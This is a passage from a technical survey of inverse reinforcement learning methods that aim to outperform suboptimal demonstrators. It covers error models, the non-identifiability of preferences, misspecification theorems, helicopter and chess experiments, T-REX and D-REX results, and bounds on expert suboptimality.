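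Part of this advantage may be easy to obtain. A planned movement has no hand tremor, and the costs penalize abrupt motion. Ziebart and colleagues mention that deleting brief jitters or repeated positions from the human recordings produced versions that dominated the originals. But the other method also planned smooth movements, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the difference between 78% and 50%.

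### Good enough for the demonstrator

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, apply subdominance to a different view of the expert. They build on Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions often "satisfice", or settle for something acceptable instead of looking for the best option. On this view, each demonstration meets certain hidden standards, such as a limit on some combination of costs. If a learner's run has zero subdominance to a demonstration, it costs no more than the demonstration under any non-negative weights, so it meets those standards too, and the learner doesn't need to find out what they are.

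Their method trains a policy to reduce subdominance without first inferring a reward. They tested it on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately suboptimal policy, and on a lunar-lander game, using demonstrations from people who weren't experts. One variant used cost features that the researchers specified, and another learned features from labels that marked demonstrations as acceptable or not. The table gives average true returns, which were not available to the learner.

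| Task | Demonstrations | Specified features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walker | 891 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 193 | −487 |

With specified features, the policy beat the average demonstration on every task, though only narrowly with human players. Three other variants of the method, including one that trained only on recorded data, scored between −76 and 6 on the human task. On hopper, a method that learns from ranked demonstrations scored 2,657, much higher than any variant.

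Dominance is a limited test because a policy can often beat the expert on every measured feature and still do much worse under the true reward, as the learned-feature result on the lunar lander shows. Shah and colleagues measured how often each policy dominated a demonstration on the specified features, relative to how often one demonstration dominated another. With the simulated demonstrations, the learned-feature policy had a ratio of 2.24, the highest of the ten methods on that task, but its true return was −269, far below the demonstrations' 113. One possible cause is that the costs are totals over a run, so a lander that crashes early accumulates less of them.

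### What known signs assume

Known signs are an assumption about the reward, so these guarantees depend on the designer giving the learner part of the answer. The condition shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. Every expert is optimal under some reward, if only a constant one, and the demonstrations can't rule that reward out. To guarantee an improvement, the learner needs information from another source that rules it out.

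However, the signs are easy to supply even when the weights are hard to write down. In driving, few people would hesitate over whether a collision is good or bad. This knowledge doesn't come from the expert's behaviour, so using it to judge the expert isn't circular. Whether it guarantees an improvement still depends on the expert, since the same three signs gave a guaranteed improvement over the bad driver but not over the fast one.

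Features that are always good or always bad are harder to find. A larger following distance is safer up to a point, after which it only holds up traffic. The designer could instead use closeness to an ideal distance, but would then have to know the ideal. Junca and Leiva similarly note that choosing a candidate set in advance is generally not trivial. They instead start with a rough guess at the whole cost function and penalize departures from it. They search over all costs between −1 and 1, including zero, so without the guess their game would guarantee nothing. With the guess, the learner can find a policy that beats the expert under the selected cost, but not necessarily under the true one.

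A more serious problem arises if the true reward depends on something the features leave out. If the omission changes the reward by at most e per step in either direction, Syed and Schapire's guarantee falls by up to 2e/(1 − γ). For the single choice of route, it falls by at most 2e, so the guaranteed improvement of 0.125 is certain to stay positive only if e is below 0.0625. Suppose the middle route is also cheaper, which adds 0.1 to its true value and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others. The middle route is then worth 0.70, the right route 0.65 and the learner's mixture 0.625. The traveller made the best choice by taking the middle route, and the learner does worse because it ignores the price.

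When a policy beats an expert on every measured feature, the feature scores don't show whether the expert made a mistake or gave up some of each feature for something the designer didn't measure.

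## Telling mistakes from preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes an optimal expert can't show how to beat the expert, because it treats everything the expert does as evidence of what the expert wants. A learner that drops this assumption can treat some of the behaviour as error. It then needs an error model, which is an assumption about how the expert's behaviour departs from optimal behaviour under the true reward. A good error model can justify doing better than the expert, but the learner can't tell from the demonstrations alone which error model is right.

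### Why predicting the expert better doesn't help

The AI researcher Paul Christiano poses a deliberately easy version of the problem. A learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even with this complete knowledge of the person's behaviour.

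Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for models in machine learning, fails as a standard here because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the learner imitate that person perfectly. To outperform the person, the learner needs an error model, which specifies which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard.

Suppose the traveller in the route example takes the middle route every day. In one model, the traveller wants to be slow. In another, the traveller has never noticed the route on the right. Both models predict every trip correctly, so observing more trips can't help us choose between them. But only the second gives the learner a reason to take a different route.

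Researchers mostly use simple error models. Some add random noise to the observations, and others assume the expert chooses at random but favours better actions. Christiano thinks this has been good enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts it will work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution. If we asked what the brain is optimizing, the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we want to learn. He expects that describing human imperfections will be about as hard as describing human behaviour in full.

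### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this difficulty by modelling a person as a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it includes all of the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner turns that reward into exactly that behaviour.

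The four pairs below are compatible with a traveller who always takes the middle route. Each is listed with what a learner would do if it optimized that pair's reward.

| Weights on time and safety | Planner | Learner's route | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | Takes the best route | Middle | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) | Takes the worst route | Left | 0.55 |
| (0, 0) | Takes the middle route whatever the reward | Any | 0.55 to 0.75 |
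| (0.5, 0.5) | Takes the second-best route | Right | 0.75 |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

Watching the expert in more environments doesn't necessarily help. In every environment, someone who always does the best thing under one reward behaves exactly like someone who always does the worst thing under its negative. If the learner can't rule out either reward, it can't avoid the risk of a large loss. Any policy's loss under a reward plus its loss under the negative of that reward equals the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two losses must be half the gap or more. For example, the gap between the best and worst routes is 0.20, and the middle route loses 0.15 under weights of (0.5, 0.5)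 and 0.05 under (−0.5, −0.5).

We might hope to solve this by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three trivial pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour:

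- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

These pairs are therefore among the simplest available. The second pair treats the person as perfectly rational and uses the same reward that earlier made an expert who drives into every ditch optimal. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward from its negative, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions to the program.

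Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair we would find sensible is more complex than the trivial ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include this bias, its exact size, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest description, but we would need to know the right pair first.

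People often agree about when others have made mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think a small number of them might be enough to infer the rest from data. The known feature signs in the previous section are one such assumption, and they let the learner beat the traveller without identifying the traveller's planner.

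Economists have a similar dispute about revealed preference, Paul Samuelson's method of deriving people's preferences from their choices by assuming that they choose rationally. Behavioural economists have criticized the method using theories such as prospect theory, which describes how people depart from standard rational choice under risk, and others have replied to those criticisms. Skalse (2025) compares inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann consider revealed preference an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

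### An expert who errs at random

The commonest error model assumes that the expert takes better actions more often. If Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the expert takes a with probability proportional to

exp(β Q*(s, a)).

This model, called Boltzmann rationality, underlies Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian learner. The number β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert chooses entirely at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. With β = 10 and the true values of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75 for the left, middle and right routes, a traveller would take them 10%, 16% and 74% of the time.

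Under this model, the learner can treat an expert's less common choices as mistakes. For a single decision, it then always takes the expert's most common choice. The table shows what happens when a learner applies this rule to two travellers, neither of whom fits the model exactly.

| Traveller | Left | Middle | Right | Traveller's average true value | Value of the commonest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
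| First | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.665 | 0.75 |
| Second | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.635 | 0.60 |

The learner beats the first traveller by 0.085 because that traveller usually makes the right choice and the rule removes the occasional mistakes. It does 0.035 worse than the second traveller, whose most common choice is a mistake, because that traveller took the best route 30% of the time and the learner never does.

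### Maximum-entropy methods

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this amounts to modelling the expert as maximizing its return plus a bonus for choosing at random. The learner can then treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

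The bonus, H(π), is the policy's causal entropy. It adds up how unpredictable the agent's action is at each step, given the current state, and discounts later steps. It leaves out randomness in the environment, because rewarding that would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The learner finds the reward weights w by repeating two steps:

1. Find the policy that maximizes w · μ(π) + H(π).
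2. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert collects more of than this policy does, and lower the weight of each feature that it collects less of.

When the features match, the learner has a random policy, π_w, that only equals the expert, as with any feature matching. But the learner also has the weights, and it can optimize them without the bonus. Let π* be the policy with the highest return under w. Since π_w maximizes return plus bonus,

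w · μ(π_w) + H(π_w) ≥ w · μ(π*) + H(π*).

The fitted policy has the expert's features, so w · μ(π_w) = w · μ_E. The bonus is never negative, so we can drop H(π*) and rearrange:

0 ≤ w · μ(π*) − w · μ_E ≤ H(π_w).

The learner can beat the expert under the inferred reward, but by no more than the randomness of the fitted policy, so if that policy has no randomness, the learner cannot improve on the expert at all. When the learner does beat the expert, the expert isn't optimal under the inferred reward, so that reward lies outside the feasible reward set.

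In the route example, only one mixture of routes matches each traveller's average features, so the fitted policy takes each route exactly as often as the traveller does. For the first traveller, the learner infers weights of about (1.23, 1.94) on time and safety, which make the right-hand route best. For the second, it infers about (−3.88, −0.62). These weights represent the traveller as disliking both speed and safety, and they make the middle route best.

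The learner's gain under its inferred reward depends only on the frequencies 20%, 30% and 50%, not on which routes they belong to, so it is 0.34 in both cases. Under the true reward, the learner beats only the first traveller.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the expert's most common action in a task with several steps isn't always the best one. Suppose one road leads to a single inn worth 1, and another leads to a town with three inns worth 0.9 each. Without discounting, the model adds a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.10, for choosing at random among the three inns. The second road is then worth 2.0 to this expert, who takes it 73% of the time, although the first road leads to the better inn. A learner that uses this model of the expert can account for the bonus, but one that copies the most common action will take the wrong road.

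### A helicopter that outflew its pilot

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, used an error model to improve on an expert pilot of a remote-controlled helicopter. The pilot flew each aerobatic manoeuvre several times, with different mistakes each time. The researchers assumed that each flight was a noisy copy of a single path the pilot intended to fly.

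The algorithm alternates between lining the flights up in time and estimating the most likely intended path, using a rough model of how the helicopter moves. A simple average of the flights wouldn't recover that path, because the pilot flew at a slightly different pace each time, so the same moment in two flights could belong to different parts of the manoeuvre. The helicopter might also be physically unable to follow the average. Once the algorithm has estimated the path, a controller flies the helicopter with a reward that penalizes departures from it.

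Independent noise couldn't explain all the pilot's errors. The helicopter tends to drift during aerobatics and stay off-centre for a while, so errors close together in time are alike. Coates and colleagues added a separate drift term for each flight. They also gave the algorithm some of the pilot's knowledge, for example that a good flip stays in one place and a loop lies in a vertical plane. Without it, a drift shared by every flight could look like part of the manoeuvre. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the pilot's advice was a normative assumption, because it specified which regularities in the behaviour were mistakes.

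The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, though nobody had specified that loops should be round. The helicopter also flew a "tic-toc", in which it swings back and forth with its tail pointing down, on its first attempt with an inferred path, after repeated failures with a hand-written one. Coates and colleagues report that the helicopter flew at least as well as the pilot and often better.

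Some of this advantage probably came from steadier control rather than from a better idea of the manoeuvre. The computer flew the same path very consistently, and learning from its own flights reduced its average position error in a full airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later combined this method with their other helicopter research to create a general way of teaching difficult manoeuvres by demonstration.

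### Chess models that outplay their teachers' games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study whether a model that learns only by imitation can outperform every expert it imitates. They first prove that plain imitation can't do this if every input is equally likely to come from any of the experts. A model that fits such data perfectly behaves like an expert picked at random for each input. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

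But a model doesn't have to choose actions with the probabilities it learned. Low-temperature sampling shifts probability towards the most likely actions, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues show that this works like a majority vote among the experts. It is the same rule as taking the traveller's most common route and assumes the same error model, but the learner never infers a reward. They prove that low-temperature sampling beats a single expert who usually acts optimally and otherwise picks at random. It also beats a group of experts who are each perfect in one area and random elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one area.

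To test this, they trained three models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess engine. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

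For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning, averaged over positions, from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, where it was over five percentage points. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably well most of the time but make occasional blunders that other players wouldn't repeat.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. The stronger players' moves varied less, which fits this explanation, but the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. They also say their results concern the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert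 could devise.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained a language model on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts' most common answer can be right even though each expert is usually wrong, because about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

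Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and a majority vote then repeats them. A model can still do better than each expert if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that simply imitates the text gives the right answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on both subjects. Either person alone would average 50% across the two subjects.

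Plain imitation can succeed here because the two people are no longer equally likely to write about each question. The model still relies on the assumption that people write less about subjects they often get wrong. If the cryptographer wrote most of the legal text and the lawyer wrote most of the text on cryptography, the same calculation would give 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

### When the error model is wrong

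No simple error model describes people exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong the standard models can be without misleading a learner that has unlimited data. They count an inferred reward as good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one.

By this standard, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality succeeds if and only if the expert's most common actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The theorem also requires the expert to take every action at least occasionally, but the exact probabilities don't matter. The first traveller's choices don't fit the Boltzmann formula for the true values at any β, but the learner still finds the best route. It fails for the second traveller, as the theorem implies.

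A learner that assumes an optimal expert has no such tolerance. Skalse and Abate prove that if the expert departs from the learner's assumption in any way, the learner isn't guaranteed to find the right optimal policies. Replacing premise 1 with the Boltzmann model therefore makes the inference more robust and also allows for improvement on the expert.

Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter test, which a learner using the Boltzmann model passes only if it is right about everything except possibly β. With the first traveller, the learner ranks the three routes correctly but misranks some mixtures of them. Taking the left route 70% of the time and the right route otherwise has a true value of 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the middle route. Under the inferred weights of (1.23, 1.94), the mixture is worth only 1.77, compared with 1.90 for the middle route. This error does no harm if the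 learner can take the right route, but it could matter if that route were closed.

The results are much worse when the learner is wrong about the expert's discount factor or the environment's dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, we can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

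Potential-based shaping explains why, because its additions cancel over a run only at the discount factor used to construct them. If we construct them with γ = 0.90 and the true discount factor is 0.91, each visit to a state with potential Φ leaves a remainder of −0.01Φ. With Φ = 1,000, that is −10 per visit, enough to outweigh the other rewards in the walker example. Two rewards that imply the same behaviour at one discount factor can therefore imply very different behaviour at another.

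Small errors in the observed policy cause a similar problem. Suppose one traveller has weights of (0.01, 0.01) and another has weights of (−0.01, −0.01), so their preferences are opposite but weak. With β = 1, the first takes the right route 33.4% of the time and the second 33.3%. Telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of trips, and a tiny flaw in the error model could reverse the answer. Skalse and Abate prove that this weakness affects every error model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

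These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee across all possible rewards, so they don't show that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner may avoid the worst cases by considering only a limited set of rewards, but the true reward has to be in that set. They recommend checking inferred rewards carefully before relying on them, and suggest combining demonstrations with other information about what the expert wants.

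## Ranked demonstrations and stated limits on suboptimality

A learner can also use simpler information than a model of the expert's errors, such as which of several demonstrations is better or how far each expert could be from optimal. Either kind lets the learner consider rewards under which the expert isn't optimal. The learner must then infer a reward accurate enough to justify departing from what the expert did.

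### How accurate the inferred reward has to be

Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for beating the expert under the true reward. Let ‖ε‖ be the largest error of the inferred reward in any state. The learner is certain to beat the expert if

the expert's true shortfall > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

The term ε_Φ accounts for policy optimization. It is the largest difference, on any one feature, between the feature expectations of the learner's policy and those of the truly optimal policy. The theorem also assumes that the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

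The proof limits how far the learner can trail the truly optimal policy. Under the inferred reward, the gap is at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to at most 1. As we saw earlier, errors in the reward can change the difference between two returns by up to 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ), so under the true reward the gap is at most ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ). If the expert trails the optimal policy by more than this, the learner must have the higher return.

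Suppose the learner in the route example infers weights of (0.45, 0.55). Its estimated values for the left, middle and right routes are 0.515, 0.60 and 0.755, and the true values are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, so its largest error is 0.035. It takes the right route, which is the best one, so ε_Φ is zero. The factor 1/(1 − γ) does not apply to a single decision, and the expert's shortfall of 0.15 exceeds 2 × 0.035 = 0.07.

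Errors matter more in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the shortfall that the condition requires.

A learner can't check this condition, because both the expert's shortfall and the error depend on the unknown true reward. The theorem gives a condition for success, but we need other evidence that the expert is poor enough and the inferred reward good enough to meet it.

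### Why no feasible reward meets the condition

A short derivation, which goes a step beyond Brown and colleagues' theorem, shows that classical inverse reinforcement learning can never satisfy it. Write J for return under the true reward, Ĵ for return under the inferred reward, and π* for the truly optimal policy. The expert's true shortfall splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π_E) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π_E)] + [Ĵ(π_E) − J(π_E)].

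The outer brackets each compare one policy's return under the two rewards, so each is at most ‖ε‖/(1 − γ). If the inferred reward is feasible, the expert is optimal under it, and the middle bracket is at most zero. The shortfall is therefore at most 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ). The condition requires a larger shortfall, so no feasible reward can meet it.

A worse expert doesn't help, because its feasible rewards must be less accurate. If γ = 0.99 and the expert's shortfall is 10, every feasible reward differs from the true reward by at least 0.05 in some state.

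The route example shows that this bound is tight. Suppose the learner assigns a value to each route directly, without using the two features, and infers 0.55, 0.675 and 0.675. The middle route ties for best, so this reward is feasible. The largest error is 0.075, and twice that equals the expert's shortfall of 0.15. If the largest error were any smaller, the right route would have a higher inferred value than the middle one, and the reward would not be feasible.

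The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since this learner could still beat the expert by a lucky tie-break.

### What a ranking rules out

Suppose someone ranks one demonstration above another. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature totals of the better and worse demonstrations, the reward weights w must satisfy w · (μ₁ − μ₂) > 0. A reward of zero everywhere gives both demonstrations the same total, so a single strict ranking excludes it.

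A strict ranking also rules out any other constant reward if the two demonstrations are equally long. If one is longer, a reward of 1 per recorded step gives it a higher total, which may match the ranking. This matters in video games, where better players often survive longer.

Brown and colleagues estimate that each randomly chosen comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would remove about 99%. They note that nobody can draw comparisons at random in practice. Even when few candidate rewards remain, improvement over the best demonstration is not guaranteed if that demonstration is optimal under one of them.

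Suppose the traveller took the left route one day and the middle route the next, and someone correctly ranks the middle route higher. This ranking is consistent with weights of (0.5, 0.5), which make the right route best, and with weights of (−1, 0), which make the middle route best. To improve on the middle route, the learner has to choose between such rewards and rely on the one it chooses to evaluate routes that nobody has compared.

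A natural choice is (−0.6, 0.8), the weights of length 1 that separate the two demonstrations most clearly. Under these weights, the left, middle and right routes are worth −0.38, 0.12 and 0.22, so the learner takes the right route and beats the expert by 0.15. If we add a fourth route that scores 0.1 for time saved and 0.9 for safety, the learner values it at 0.66 and takes it. Its true value is only 0.50, so the learner earns 0.10 less than the expert, even though the ranking is still correct.

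### T-REX: learning from a given ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. A neural network assigns a reward to each observation, and the rewards in a clip add up to its total. If two clips have totals of A and B, the model's probability that the second is better is

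exp(B) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

If two clips have total rewards of 1 and 2, for example, the probability that the second is preferred is 73%. Training adjusts the network so that clips from higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the resulting reward.

In their main experiments, Brown and colleagues used eight Atari games. For each game, they recorded an agent 12 times at successive stages of its training and ranked the recordings by true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network. For most games, they trained it on 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. The clip from the better recording always started at the same point in the game as the other clip or later, which encouraged the network to reward progress.

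They also paid online workers to compare the same recordings. Each pair received six judgements, and the majority decided the ranking.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' comparisons | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
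| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. These figures are for the best of three training runs, which the researchers picked using the true score. A learner without access to that score couldn't have picked the run this way.

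Some of the improvements are also weak evidence that the network inferred the right reward. In Q*bert, the learner found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations included this trick, and the inferred reward predicted true scores poorly in that game. In Pong, the network learned to assign high reward to long, close games. Playing that way still beat the best demonstration, which lost by six points, even though the goal of Pong is to win.

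T-REX was also trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, and it beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman. Brown and colleagues note that these two games and Hero all involve mazes and several competing objectives.

In simulated robot tasks, T-REX trained its learner on the inferred reward plus a hand-written penalty for effort. With the weakest set of demonstrations, a two-legged "half-cheetah" travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration. But with a better set of demonstrations for a four-legged robot, the learner travelled 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. In a one-legged hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of comparisons.

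T-REX therefore relies on two assumptions in addition to the demonstrations. Most of the comparisons must be correct, and the features that distinguish better demonstrations from poor ones must also distinguish even better behavior from the best demonstration. The comparisons support the second assumption only within the range of quality they cover.

### D-REX: making a ranking by adding noise

Rankings take effort, and many datasets don't include them. In one test of T-REX, Brown and colleagues instead ranked recordings of a learning agent by age, assuming that later attempts were better. Their next method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), creates its own ranking:

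1. Train a policy to copy the expert's actions.
2. Run the copy several times at different noise levels. A noise level of 25% means that it acts at random a quarter of the time.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Infer a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and optimize it.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues started with ten demonstrations and generated 100 runs at five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. For each robot task, they used one demonstration and 20 noise levels. The method assumes that the copied policy is better than acting at random and that adding noise makes it steadily worse.

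To support this, they calculate how often a noisy copy makes a mistake. If the copy takes the best action with probability b before noise is added, and the noise level is n, the share of mistakes is about 1 − b(1 − n). With b = 0.6, this share rises from 40% without noise to 70% at n = 0.5 and 100% at n = 1. The calculation assumes many actions, only one best action in each state, and a copy that is equally reliable everywhere.

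The assumption fails for the traveller who always takes the middle route. This choice is always a mistake, and choosing at random would raise the average value from 0.60 to 0.633. Noise therefore improves the traveller's results, so D-REX would rank the runs in the wrong order.

The two travellers from the previous section who vary their routes average 0.665 and 0.635, so both do better than random choice, the second only slightly. If the learner weights each feature by how much more of it the traveller collects than random choice would, it takes the right route in both cases. With the second traveller it gains 0.115, whereas the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models led to the middle route, so the same choices support different conclusions depending on the assumption we add.

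The last column of the table below is for an agent that had no demonstrations and received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| Half-cheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
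| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where the expert won on average but the learner lost by nearly ten points. As with T-REX, the figures are for the best of three training runs. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points, so it is weak evidence that the learner inferred the expert's aim.

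In three of the seven games, an agent that tried only to survive also beat the best demonstration, so some of D-REX's advantage over the expert may come from rewarding survival. But survival can't explain D-REX's results in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can stay alive by doing nothing.

Brown and colleagues also found that the learner sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. To prevent this, they supplemented each game's data with four recordings of an agent doing nothing, which they ranked last. They acknowledge that this gives the learner some knowledge of the task, although doing nothing is usually worse than trying.

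*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) criticizes D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. D-REX places the middle level's reward halfway between the other two whether the levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise should hardly matter. The paper measures how performance falls with noise in Atari games and robot tasks, and finds that the halfway rule is generally wrong. It proposes learning the relationship from runs in the environment instead.

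### Limits on how bad each expert can be

A ranking isn't always available, since two experts may be equally good overall but skilled at different things. Kim and colleagues, in work from May 2026, instead use an upper limit on each expert's shortfall. They accept a reward if every expert's shortfall under it is within that expert's limit.

The calculation extends their linear program for an optimal expert, which required the average of the table v(s) over the starting states to equal the expert's return. The average may now exceed each expert's return by up to that expert's limit, and the same table has to work for all the experts. Adding an expert shrinks the set of rewards exactly when the new expert's limit is below its largest shortfall under the rewards already in the set, and otherwise leaves the set unchanged.

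Two theorems concern the mismatch, which is the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short of optimal under any remaining reward. Both assume that the stated limits are correct.

One theorem applies when some mixture of the experts behaves almost optimally. Its bound is

mismatch ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d is the occupancy measure of the mixture, d* is that of the optimal policy, and ε is the average of the experts' limits, weighted by their shares in the mixture. The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The mixture's shortfall is at most ε under any remaining reward, and because no reward exceeds 1, replacing the mixture with the optimal policy changes the return by at most the other term. If the difference in visits is 0.1 and the limit is 0.02, the mismatch is at most 0.12.

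The other theorem doesn't need a near-optimal expert. Suppose r is a bad reward, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires some expert k and some reward r′ under which the optimal policy really is optimal, with two properties:

- changing the reward from r′ to r helps the optimal policy more than it helps expert k;
- under r′, expert k's shortfall is within δ of its limit.

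Expert k's shortfall under r is then the sum of the optimal policy's shortfall (more than δ), the extra benefit that the optimal policy gets from the change of reward (more than 0), and expert k's shortfall under r′ (at least the limit minus δ). This sum exceeds the limit, so the set excludes r. If such an expert exists for every bad reward, the mismatch is at most δ.

Stated limits on each expert's suboptimality can let several poor experts together reveal good behaviour. But each limit has to be nearly exact under some suitable reward. A loose limit is easier to justify but less likely to meet the theorem's condition.

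### Why upper limits need a comparison

Upper limits on suboptimality never exclude a constant reward, so on their own they can't guarantee an improvement over any of the experts. Low mismatch doesn't guarantee one either, because a constant reward has no mismatch.

We can derive a stronger result by mixing any reward r with a constant reward c to get tr + (1 − t)c, where t is between 0 and 1. The constant part adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the mixture ranks all policies exactly as r does, but every shortfall is only t times as large.

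Suppose all the limits are 0.1, and under some bad reward the experts fall short by up to 0.5 and the optimal policy by 0.4. With t = 0.2, the experts' shortfalls drop to at most 0.1, so the diluted reward passes. The optimal policy still appears worse than some other policy, but by only 0.08.

If all the limits are above zero, the set contains a diluted copy of every reward, so the limits alone do not rule out any ranking of policies. Kim and colleagues' theorems still hold because they concern the size of the mismatch, which dilution reduces.

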